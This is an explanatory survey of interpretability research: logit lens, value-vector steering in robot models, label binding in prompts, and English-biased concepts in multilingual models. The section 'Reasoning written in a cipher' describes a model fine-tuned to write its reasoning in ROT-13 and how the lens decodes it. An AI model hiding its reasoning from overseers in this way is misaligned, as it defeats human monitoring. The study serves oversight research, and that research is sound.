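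In the fourth list, six of the ten tokens are forms of *low* and the other four come from source code. Häon and colleagues chose their steering vectors by counting keywords among each vector's top ten tokens, so the source-code tokens did not count against this vector. The same rule put two vectors in the "low" group whose lists also include *high*. One of those lists includes *low*, *medium* and *high*, which suggests the vector relates to levels in general rather than low ones.

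### The old-dictionary objection

Even a clean list of English words may be left over from earlier training. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, calculated only on action tokens. An ordinary word is therefore never the correct next token, so its unembedding row gets only small gradients, like an unused token's row. These gradients shrink as the model learns to output only action tokens. Adam can amplify them, but the resulting updates move all the words' rows in similar directions, which does little to change the order of the words in a list.

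Robot training also puts little pressure on the value vectors to lose their words. The most direct part of a value vector's update follows the difference between the correct token's row and the probability-weighted average of all rows. In robot training, the correct token is always an action token and nearly all the probability belongs to action tokens, so this is a difference between action rows. It changes the vector's score for *slow* only to the extent that those rows overlap with the row for *slow*. Signals from later layers can change the vector in other ways, but nothing in the training rewards removing an old word.

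The unembedding rows for words could thus stay much the same after robot training. Projecting value vectors onto them would then still produce English words, even if the robot model no longer used the corresponding concepts. Lists of English words obtained after robot training show that the value vectors have not moved far from their old positions, but not what the rest of the network now does with them.

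The objection applies more to some models than to others. It fits OpenVLA best, because OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, which has separate input and output matrices. π0-FAST is built on Gemma, which uses one matrix for both, so the words in an instruction still affect their shared rows from the input side. This may be one reason the words in DROID's instructions became slightly more common in the lists. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on web data and robot data together, so ordinary words were still correct answers in part of the training, and their rows had to stay useful.

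A robot model's value vectors can still have readable lists of top tokens after the model has lost nearly all ability to answer in words. In tests by Hancock and colleagues, OpenVLA scored 0 on ten of 12 benchmarks of questions about pictures, while the vision-language model it was built from scored above 0 on all 12. Yet Häon and colleagues found OpenVLA value vectors whose five top tokens were all forms of *up*. The low scores don't prove that OpenVLA has stopped using the tokens' original meanings internally, because it may still have the concepts but output movements whatever the question.

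### Steering with "fast" and "slow"

An intervention can test whether the concepts still matter. Häon and colleagues replaced the activations of a chosen set of neurons S with a fixed number α while the model was running. This changes the output of the feed-forward block by

Σ_(i∈S) (α − m_i) v_i

If the vectors listed under *slow* still encode slowness in a way that later layers use, the robot should move more slowly.

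They first tried this in simulation, with a version of OpenVLA trained for ten long household tasks. They hand-picked vectors with tokens about speed, grouped them into "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 vectors each, and set α to values from 2 to 20. They ran each task ten times per setting. On average, the "fast" clusters led to 27.73% more displacement of the robot's hand than the "slow" ones, and in some settings the difference reached 148.54%. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the "fast" cluster sped up the arm or the "slow" one slowed it down.

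The effect also varied widely across the ten comparisons, from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so at least one seems to have gone slightly the wrong way. Häon and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all ten. For paired data, an effect of 0.091 would normally need about 1,300 pairs to reach that significance level, but each setting had only 100 runs. The test may have treated individual time steps as separate data points, although they are not independent.

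In a second experiment, clusters with tokens such as *up* produced an average displacement along the y-axis of 0.098 when the vectors came from all layers, 0.086 when they came from the later half and only 0.007 when they came from the earlier half. In Query Lens, too, direct projections of early vectors predicted very little about a model's output.

The tests on a physical robot had more controls. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on two tasks for a UR5 robot arm. In one, the arm lifted a toy penguin into a basket at a low, medium or high height. In the other, it put a toy seal on a plate at a slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions in the training data never mentioned height or speed. For each steering direction, they chose six value vectors by keyword and set their activations to 10. They ran each condition ten times and compared the steered model with an unsteered model, a model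 that had the keyword in its instruction, and a model steered with six random vectors.

The "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements. Both had a stronger effect than adding the words to the instruction, and the random vectors made little difference. But the "high" and "fast" vectors gave results close to the unsteered model's. Häon and colleagues suggest the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done at each step. The test therefore measures predicted movements, not how a steered robot completes the task.

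### How much the steering results settle

The steering results count against the old-dictionary objection. If later layers no longer used the old concepts, vectors chosen by English keywords should do no better than random ones, but the vectors for "low" and "slow" did better than random.

The comparison leaves other explanations open, however. The random condition used the same six vectors throughout, so it doesn't show how much results vary between random choices. Those vectors may also have come from different layers than the steering vectors. If the paper numbers its vectors layer by layer, with 16,384 neurons per layer as in PaliGemma's language model, 21 of the 24 steering vectors come from layers 15 to 17. Six vectors drawn at random from all 18 layers would include only one from those three layers on average, and the simulation had already shown that depth matters.

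The 12 "high" and "fast" vectors all come from the same three layers and had little effect, so strong activations in late layers are not enough to make the arm move lower or more slowly.

The two successful directions also resemble what a damaged model might do. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced hidden states in OpenVLA with slightly inaccurate reconstructions. When these runs failed, the model's commands typically fell to almost zero and stayed there. An intervention that merely disturbs a model could therefore look like "slow". Making a robot move faster or lift its arm higher, the two directions that failed, probably requires a more specific change. This explanation is only a possibility, because Jin and colleagues tested a different model from the one on the UR5 arm.

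The "slow" cluster may also slow the arm without representing the concept of slowness. Four of the top ten tokens of one of its vectors are action tokens, so the vector directly raises the scores of particular movement codes. If those codes describe small movements, the arm slows down. One of the "fast" vectors has two action tokens in its top ten. A stricter comparison would use random vectors from the same layers with equally strong effects on the action tokens.

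*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with models that steer a robot through buildings. One, DualVLN, outputs arrow symbols instead of words for most directions. The researchers counted the value vectors with *forward*, *left*, *right*, *stop* or an arrow among their top 20 tokens, both in DualVLN and in the model it came from, Qwen2.5-VL. After training, the words still appeared among the top tokens, and arrows had become more common, particularly in the last layers. An arrow already indicates a direction, so these repurposed tokens are much easier to interpret than OpenVLA's.

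They then changed the activations of the neurons linked to these words in five test episodes. Promoting *left* over *right* raised left movements by 7.8% and lowered right ones by 3.0%. Promoting *forward* over *turn* raised forward movements by 3.2% and lowered left turns by 19.3%, but lowered right turns by only 0.8%. These changes are in the directions you would expect from the words, which again counts against the idea that the model doesn't use their meanings. The test had only five episodes and no random vectors for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the words.

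### Do instructions still affect the movements?

Many recent robot models don't use action tokens. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) notes that models based on diffusion or flow matching turn random noise directly into movements, often in a separate network, the action expert, which receives information from the vision-language model. In OpenVLA, the logit lens projection still ranks tokens correctly and only the printed labels need replacing, although Jin and colleagues conclude that the logit lens does not carry over to robot models because actions are not words. Relabeling is not possible in an action expert that produces continuous movements, because no row of an unembedding matrix stands for a movement.

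Researchers can still test whether language affects what these models do. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that all five robot models it studied encode the instruction internally, but four of them rely more on the camera images whenever the scene reveals the goal. With an empty instruction, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, fell only from 99.2% to 96.0% on one set of tasks, but from 98.8% to 12.0% on another. So a concept can be present in the hidden states but make little difference to a particular movement.

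In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi looked at where instructions take effect inside two newer models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms, reversing directions such as *left* and *right*, naming objects that were not in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

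To measure a layer's role, they used activation patching in the action expert. They ran the model once with the original instruction and once with the changed one, then repeated the second run with one layer's activation copied from the first. The effect of layer ℓ is

M(changed run with the original activation at ℓ) − M(changed run)

where M is the error of the predicted movement compared with the demonstration. If the copied activation reduces the error, the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement. Because this takes a separate run for every layer, they first estimated the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching, and then checked selected layers exactly.

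Both models reacted strongly to empty instructions and especially to reversed directions. Synonyms, more general terms and absent objects had weaker effects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost as little effect as using a synonym, even though the task became impossible. GR00T reacted mostly in its earlier layers, while π0.5 reacted in its earliest layers and some later ones.

The gradient shortcut worked for only one of the models. Its estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the shortcut estimated almost no effect at four layers where exact patching showed a large one. The conclusions about π0.5 therefore depend on the smaller set of layers that Wulff and Cangelosi checked with exact patching.

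Changing a direction word changes the movement, so language is unlikely to be merely a leftover in such models. The results don't show that the models interpret the word correctly, because Wulff and Cangelosi always compare the prediction with the original demonstration. If *left* is changed to *right*, a model that correctly moves right gets a higher error, as does one whose movement is merely disrupted by the change. They also copy activations a whole layer at a time, and only within the action expert, so the study can't show whether the effect depends on neurons in the vision-language model whose top-token lists contain *left*, *up* or *slow*.

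## Labels whose meaning is set by the prompt

Prompts, like fine-tuning, can repurpose tokens. In a multiple-choice question, *B* stands for whichever answer is printed next to it. Someone who uses a language model to classify film reviews can name the two classes *foo* and *bar*, or swap the labels *positive* and *negative*. These tokens are common in training text, so their unembedding rows are well trained and a detector of under-trained tokens should not flag them. A reading can still go wrong, because the model may have determined an answer before it links it to the letter or class name the reader is looking for.

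### How far a prompt can redefine a word

Researchers usually set such meanings through demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt before the question. A model that learns a task from demonstrations alone is doing in-context learning.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per class with the labels flipped, so that positive reviews were labeled *negative* and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Smaller models, and every version of the original GPT-3, fell no further than about chance. When the labels were *foo* and *bar* instead, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones.

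Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at using *foo* and *bar* as labels but worse at following flipped labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to restore the ability to follow flipped labels by fine-tuning the same models on 22 datasets with arbitrary words, numbers and letter strings as labels. The models' performance on flipped labels improved by 26.5 to 34.0 percentage points, but only to about chance on average.

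*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tests eight small open models of the kind interpretability researchers often use. The models have 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the prompts contain up to eight demonstrations. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations.

| Task | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Answers that followed the flipped labels |
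|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), 2 classes | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB), 2 classes | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Logical relation of two sentences (SNLI), 3 classes | 74.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| News topics (AG News), 4 classes | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On film reviews, the model followed the old meaning about half the time and the new meaning the other half. On news topics, about a third of its answers matched neither. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and those two labels are never the same.

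The paper's conclusion that small models cannot flip their labels is probably too strong. Its prompts also told the model to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial news, though it needed many more demonstrations than it needed to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks.

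Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that Llama 2 models could learn from demonstrations to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, which they could not have known from training. But when labels went against a preference from training, performance levelled off before the models had fully adopted the new meaning. So when a prompt flips the labels, neither the usual meaning of *positive* nor the new one reliably shows how the model is using the token.

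### An answer without a name

A hidden state can contain the answer even when the logit lens doesn't show it, as a toy model illustrates. The hidden states have two coordinates, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for *A* and (−1, 0) for *B*. An early layer produces (0, 3) if the first option is correct and (0, −3) if the second is. Both letters get a logit of 0 in either case, so the logit lens gives each of them 50%, even though the sign of the second coordinate always shows which option is correct.

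A later layer links the chosen option to its letter, a step known as symbol binding. If the first option is correct and the prompt calls it *A*, the layer adds (3, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 3), and *A* gets a probability of about 99.8%. If the prompt calls the first option *B*, the layer adds (−3, 0) and *B* becomes the most likely answer. The second coordinate is the same in both prompts because the chosen option is the same.

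Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, describe the same gap mathematically. With two labels, the model prefers *A* to *B* when

(u_A − u_B) · h > 0

Only the part of the hidden state h along u_A − u_B affects the choice between labels A and B. The two classes of hidden states may be easy to separate along some other direction. Yang and colleagues define maximum separability as the largest share of hidden states that a single flat boundary can classify correctly, and prove that the model's accuracy can't exceed it. Accuracy reaches this limit if the best separating direction is parallel to u_A − u_B and no other token outranks the two labels.

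They measured both properties in seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, and only then did alignment with the label rows rise. Adding the demonstrations changed separability little but improved alignment a lot. The demonstrations seem to help mainly by connecting a distinction the model already makes to the right label tokens. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces part of this connection to particular attention heads, which rotate hidden states towards the correct label's unembedding row.

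In the extreme case, a token's meaning holds only within one sequence. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes small transformers trained on arithmetic problems in which every token is a variable of this kind. The unembedding rows of such a model can be well trained, but no fixed table of strings could give their meanings.

### When the answer letter appears

Multiple-choice questions are the most common case of symbol binding, and researchers often study them with the logit lens. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tracked the logits of the answer letters at the last position of the prompt. For Qwen3-4B on a set of common-sense questions, the top-ranked letter was correct 26% of the time just before layer 25 (chance is 25%). Accuracy jumped to 87% at layer 25 and ended at 86%. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar jump at layer 18 on three of four datasets. They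 conclude that the model essentially selects its answer at the layer where the jump occurs.

The measurement shows when the letter rises, but the model may work out the answer at a different point. In Qwen, the jump came at layer 25 for both common-sense and graduate-level science questions. A step that attaches a letter to an already chosen option could easily come at the same layer every time, whereas we might expect harder questions to take more layers to solve.

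Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens with activation patching in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They ran the same question twice, moving the correct option so that the answer was *A* in the first run and *B* in the second. They then copied the last position's hidden state at one layer from the second run into the first and recorded which letter the model predicted.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying a hidden state from before layer 24 did not change the chosen letter. Copying the hidden state from layer 24 did, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. The largest increases for the correct letter in the vocabulary projection came later, at layers 26 and 29. The hidden state therefore contained the information needed to choose the letter before the letter stood out in the projection.

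Unusual letters produced a more misleading reading. When the options were labelled *Q*, *Z*, *R* and *X*, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave noticeable probability to *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The prediction then switched abruptly to the prompt's labels, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Before the switch, *A* probably stood for "the first option". Someone who tracked only *Q* would have concluded that the model was still undecided, and someone who saw *A* ranked first might have thought it had misread the question.

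Further patching supports this explanation. When Wiegreffe and colleagues changed only the labels, from letters to numbers, and kept the correct option in the same place, the layer that mattered was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 encodes the token that names it. Their results cover only questions that the models answered correctly.

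The answer can also be present earlier in the text, where a lens applied only to the last position would miss it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the winning option from hidden states at several points in the prompt. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on science questions for schoolchildren. In ordinary prompts the first option is always *A*, so a probe could succeed by detecting either the option's place in the list or its letter. To separate the two, they shuffled the letters, kept the options in order and applied the same probes again.

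Right after the last option, before the request for an answer, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list but no longer its letter. Close to where the model has to answer, they could identify the letter but not the place. The toy model follows the same order, choosing an option first and attaching a letter later.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also changed the signals they had found. Changing the "winner" signal at the final opening bracket, just before the letter, strongly affected the answer, while changing it right after the last option had a negligible effect.

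A different early signal did affect the answer. At the end of each option's line, one direction in the hidden state indicates whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues changed only the value along this direction, giving a wrong option the value of a correct one and the correct option the value of a wrong one. This moved the logit of the wrong option's letter toward its level in a prompt where that letter was correct, covering 75% to 87% of the gap in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. They interpret the direction as partly tied to the letter, but a mark meaning "this option is right" would produce the same result, since moving it to another option would make that option's letter the answer.

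A low score for *B* in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet selected an answer. The selection may lie along a direction that the letters' rows don't pick up, at an earlier position in the text, or under a different token, such as *A* for *Q*. The lens shows when the model names the answer, but the model can select it at any point before that.

### False demonstrations, layer by layer

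In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens to find where in a model wrong demonstrations take effect. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, with demonstrations whose labels were either all correct or all swapped according to a fixed rule. Because models often favour one label regardless of the input, the researchers measured calibrated accuracy. In a two-class task, this measure counts a prediction as correct if the right label's probability is above its median over the dataset. A constant preference for one label also raises that label's median, so it doesn't affect the score.

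In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false demonstrations. For the open model GPT-J, accuracy in the two cases diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, it kept rising with true demonstrations and fell with false ones. With false demonstrations, predictions read out after layer 16 averaged 47.7% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for the full model. With true demonstrations, stopping at layer 16 made little difference (64.0% against 65.5%).

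The researchers traced part of the decline to attention heads in the late layers that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely narrowed it. This is causal evidence, independent of the lens, that false labels enter the computation late.

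The early readings work only because the labels are ordinary words. Training has already tied the rows for *positive* and *negative* to praise and criticism, so a hidden state that encodes praise can give *positive* a higher score before the model has used the demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues repeated the film review task with the labels *A* and *B*. Accuracy still declined in the late layers, but in the early layers it was no better than chance.

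They conclude that the true meaning of the labels matters for their results. Accuracy is at chance in the early hidden states because only the demonstrations connect *A* with praise. An early hidden state can therefore encode praise clearly without scoring *A* above *B*. The same hidden states could be scored against *positive* and *negative*, even though the prompt no longer uses those words as labels. If those scores separated good reviews from bad ones, the model would have recognised the sentiment before linking it to *A* or *B*.

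### Eight demonstrations with the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied a more extreme prompt. The model must label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as *dog* or *cat*. All eight demonstrations have the label *cat*, and the test item describes a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters chose *dog* over *cat* in at most 12% of cases. In a control prompt with a balanced mix of labels, they did so in 51% to 86%.

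Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. In layers 9 to 11, *dog* scored higher than *cat* for about 100% of the dog descriptions under both kinds of prompt. In the all-*cat* prompts, that share fell to 0% by layer 14, while the control ended at 49%. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer in its middle layers and the upper layers then override it.

Comparing two conditions with the same lens and the same target token does remove one kind of error. Suppose that at layer ℓ the lens shows a gap between the logits of *dog* and *cat* of

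gap shown = true gap + b_ℓ

where the true gap is what a perfect lens would show, and b_ℓ is an error that is the same for every prompt. Subtracting the gap in one condition from the gap in the other cancels b_ℓ. If the lens shows a gap of 6 in the control and 4 with all-*cat* demonstrations, the difference of 2 is real even if both numbers are far too high.

The error doesn't cancel for accuracy, which depends only on which token scores higher. If b_ℓ is 5, measured gaps of 6 and 4 correspond to true gaps of 1 and −1. The lens counts both as correct, although the true gap in the all-*cat* condition favours *cat*. So the comparison supports the claim that the two conditions separate in the upper layers, but it doesn't establish that the model had the right answer in the middle ones. The error also doesn't cancel between conditions if it varies with the prompt, which is plausible when one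 prompt repeats *cat* eight times and the other doesn't.

The test measures accuracy only on descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured *dog* in layers 9 to 11 whatever the text would also score about 100% in both conditions. The control's final score of 49% adds to the doubt, since even with balanced demonstrations the model ends up preferring *cat* for about half of the dogs. Testing descriptions of cats would show whether the lens has this bias. If it also ranked *dog* first for those, the middle-layer reading would reflect a constant bias, which the calibrated accuracy that Halawi and colleagues used would remove.

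Liu also used patching, which doesn't rely on the lens. For each test item, Liu copied the output of the attention blocks at the last position from the control run into the all-*cat* run, and measured

recovery = (P_patched − P_all-cat) / (P_control − P_all-cat)

where P is the probability of *dog*. Copying the five most effective layers (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15) recovered 89% of the gap. The best single layer recovered only 6.7%, and the best three together 41.9%. In Pythia-1B, three layers were enough for 98.4%.

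The patching shows that attention in these layers carries the effect of the demonstrations to the output. It is weaker evidence that the middle layers had already computed the answer, because the control prompt includes demonstrations with the label *dog*, and the copied vectors may bring in that label. Copying all 16 layers necessarily recovers 100%, because the last position then receives exactly the same information as in the control run.

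Three of the five layers also come before layer 11, where the lens accuracy is still about 100% in both conditions. If these layers contribute to the recovery, the two runs already differ there in ways that affect the answer, but the identical accuracies don't show it. The behaviour is still consistent with the model retaining its knowledge despite the misleading labels. One correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last among the eight, but had no effect when placed first.

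Liu then replaced the labels with nonsense. When all eight demonstrations had the label *foo*, the four models tested gave *foo* more than 92% of the probability. When the labels were a random mix of *foo*, *bar*, *vex*, *nit* and *orb*, the models gave these five tokens a combined 42% to 67%, and *dog* stayed below 0.2%. The nonsense words were unrelated to the descriptions, so there was no rule to learn. If *foo* is the top token in the last layer of such a run, this shows that the model has picked up the format of the prompt, but not whether it has recognised the dog.

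Liu interprets these results to mean that the model treats the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. A test with four animals suggests that this limit is less strict for ordinary words. When the demonstrations used *cat*, *bird* and *fish* but never *dog*, Llama-3.2-1B still gave *dog* a probability of 34.5% for descriptions of dogs, and Qwen3-8B gave it 40.9%. Pythia-1B gave it only 3.5%.

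Liu ran the lens only on prompts with real animal names, so we don't know whether *dog* rises in the middle layers when every label is nonsense. If it did, and *cat* likewise rose there for descriptions of cats, that would be better evidence of a hidden answer than the all-*cat* experiment, because the model could not copy either word from the labels.

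## Reasoning written in a cipher

When a prompt redefines its labels, projected tokens can fail to show an answer that the model has already computed. With a cipher, they can instead be easier to read than the model's output. In one experiment, a model's enciphered reasoning was unreadable, while its middle layers projected to plain English. This is probably the best evidence that vocabulary projection can recover meaning hidden in the output tokens.

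### A model that reasons in ROT-13

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people who oversee the models can read those steps. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether researchers could still recover the steps if a model wrote them in a cipher. They chose ROT-13, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so that *state* becomes *fgngr*. Applying it twice restores the original text.

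The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to reason in ROT-13 because none of the open models they tried could do so legibly when prompted. To make the training data, they collected the model's own responses to prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the answers in English. After filtering, they had 85,500 samples.

They then tested the model on 50 two-step questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. For the first American woman in space, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California to answer Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. The right person appeared in its reasoning in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling errors.

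### Recovering the English text

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens at each layer and checked whether the top token was the English translation of the word the model was writing. Matches were most frequent near layer 58 of 80.

To recover whole passages, they took the top token at every position in layer 58 and dropped repeats, because a word in ROT-13 usually takes several tokens and its translation can stay at the top for several positions. A small language model, Llama-8B, then rewrote the list as readable English. A larger one, Llama-70B, compared this text with the true reasoning and rated the similarity from 0 to 10.

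In one of the two baselines, the grader compared the reasoning for two randomly chosen questions, which shows how much similarity comes from shared phrases such as "step by step". In the other, the grader received the raw ROT-13 text. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list the numbers. Lists from layer 58 scored much higher than lists from layer 40, and averaging the logits of several layers around 58 hardly helped. The best method kept only the layer 58 tokens whose scores passed a confidence threshold.

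For a question about the US president in 1905, the filtered list began "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The unfiltered list from layer 40 also contained *Roosevelt* and *York*, but mixed with word fragments and code-like tokens such as *.scalablytyped*. The filtered list contains no code-like tokens, so a confidence threshold may also help remove those that reach the top only because no token scores highly.

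The rewriting step can introduce errors. In a question about the secretary of state in 2009, the lens produced *Cond* several times, as well as *Hillary*, *Clinton* and *Barack Obama*. The rewritten text included Condoleezza Rice and George W. Bush before reaching Clinton as the answer. The true reasoning doesn't mention Rice. She was Clinton's predecessor, so *Cond* could reflect a candidate answer that the model represented but didn't write down, or it could be noise. In the Sally Ride example, the rewritten text included her year of birth, which was in neither the list nor the true reasoning.

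Llama-8B's own knowledge may therefore have raised some of the scores. It can't explain most of the result, because the same model also rewrote the lists from layer 40, which scored much lower. Choosing the layer is a more practical problem. Fang and Marks call the pipeline fully unsupervised, but they knew layer 58 worked best because they had compared each layer with the decoded text. Someone without the key would have to choose a layer by how much its tokens resemble English.

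### Why the middle layers still read as English

Fang and Marks did not train the input embedding and unembedding matrices. They changed only the attention and feed-forward weights, using low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps each original matrix W and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

In this experiment B had eight columns and A had eight rows, so the correction could change a matrix's output along at most eight directions. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the 67 million in W. Under these limits, the easiest solution is probably to leave most of the English computation in place and add the encoding near the end.

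A simpler code shows why keeping the unembedding matrix unchanged helps. Suppose the code replaces *state* with *lamp*, and each word is a single token. If training could change every matrix, the model could learn the code by swapping the two tokens' rows in the embedding and unembedding matrices. The hidden states would stay the same, but the logit lens would print *lamp* where it used to print *state*. If both matrices are frozen, the layers have to move the hidden state from the row for *state* to the row for *lamp*, and the lens can show *state* at any layer before that move.

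Even with frozen rows, fine-tuning could have changed what the middle layers represent. A second test by Fang and Marks suggests that it mostly didn't. They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of an English name, such as "Sally Ride", and subtracted the average state for random words. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the hidden states during the encoded reasoning. The similarity rose where the encoded text mentioned the name, and the difference from random positions was largest around layer 20.

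This test doesn't use the unembedding matrix, so it supports the lens result independently. It also shows that English-like representations are present nearly 40 layers before the layer where the lens works best. Old word rows may survive in robot models too, but those models have no hidden text to check each word against.

### English in multilingual models

The same pattern had already appeared in models that write ordinary languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They asked it, for example, to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese. In the middle layers the logit lens showed *flower*, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word replaced it only near the final layer.

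In the 70-billion-parameter version, which also has 80 layers, no language stood out in layers 1 to 40. English dominated in layers 41 to 70 and Chinese in the last ten. The best layer for ROT-13 falls within the English range, which suggests that the fine-tuned model treats the cipher somewhat like another language. *Flower* might appear in the middle layers because the model translates into English internally, or only because its representation of a flower lies closer to the English row than to the Chinese one.

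Wendler and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because of a measure they call token energy. It compares a hidden state h with all the unembedding rows:

E(h)² = mean_i cos²(u_i, h) / mean_(i,j) cos²(u_i, u_j)

Token energy is based on the average squared cosine between h and a row, divided by the average between two rows. It stayed at about 20% throughout the English phase and rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English. Much of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that have little effect on any token's score. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts biased towards English rather than with English words.

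A toy model shows how a vector that encodes only a concept can decode to an English word. Its first coordinate encodes the concept of a flower and its second encodes the output language. The unembedding row for *flower* is (1, −0.5), and the row for its Chinese translation is (0.6, 0.8). A middle-layer state of (5, 0) encodes the concept but no language. It gives logits of 5 and 3, so *flower* gets 88% of the probability because its row has the larger concept component. If a later layer adds (0, 4), the logits become 3 and 6.2, and the Chinese word gets 96%.

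### Evidence on each side

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, a deliberately multilingual model, and 71% in Gemma 2 27B. Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often than most function words.

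They also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. This is causal evidence that English matters, but it doesn't show that the model uses English words internally. If the model handles English best, English sentences may simply give a cleaner estimate of a concept shared across languages.

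Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find evidence for concepts shared across languages. They ran Llama 2 7B on two prompts, one translating "book" from German to Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last position's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Copying from before layer 12 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Copying from layer 12 to about layer 16 produced "lemon" in Italian, and copying from later layers produced "book" in Italian. The model thus determines the output language in earlier layers than the concept, and patching can change the language without changing the concept.

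In a further experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced a word's representation with the average of its representations in several languages. This improved the translations. The average should have been useless if each language had its own incompatible representation, so the result fits a concept shared by all the languages, though that concept could still lie closest to the English rows.

The most recent patching study, *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), complicates both accounts. Qian and Scherrer copied hidden states from translations that Gemma 3 4B did well into ones it did badly. When the successful run was a translation into English, copying its state from layer 16 made the failing run switch to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the effect didn't depend on the content. The sentence's content started to matter at layer 17,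 and the choice of a particular non-English language was settled only around layer 24. The same order appeared in a Qwen and a Llama model.

English therefore seems to be a default output language that the model can represent before it represents what to say. This is more than a concept lying near English rows, but it doesn't show that the model composes a sentence in English and then translates it, since the English signal comes before the content.

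How much English a researcher finds also depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens (which adds a learned correction for each layer) and a classifier that compares a state with typical states for each language. The plain logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two favoured the languages used in the task. These results need not contradict one another, because a hidden state can lie among the typical states for Turkish text and still project to an English word. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for deciding which method best reflects the model's computation.

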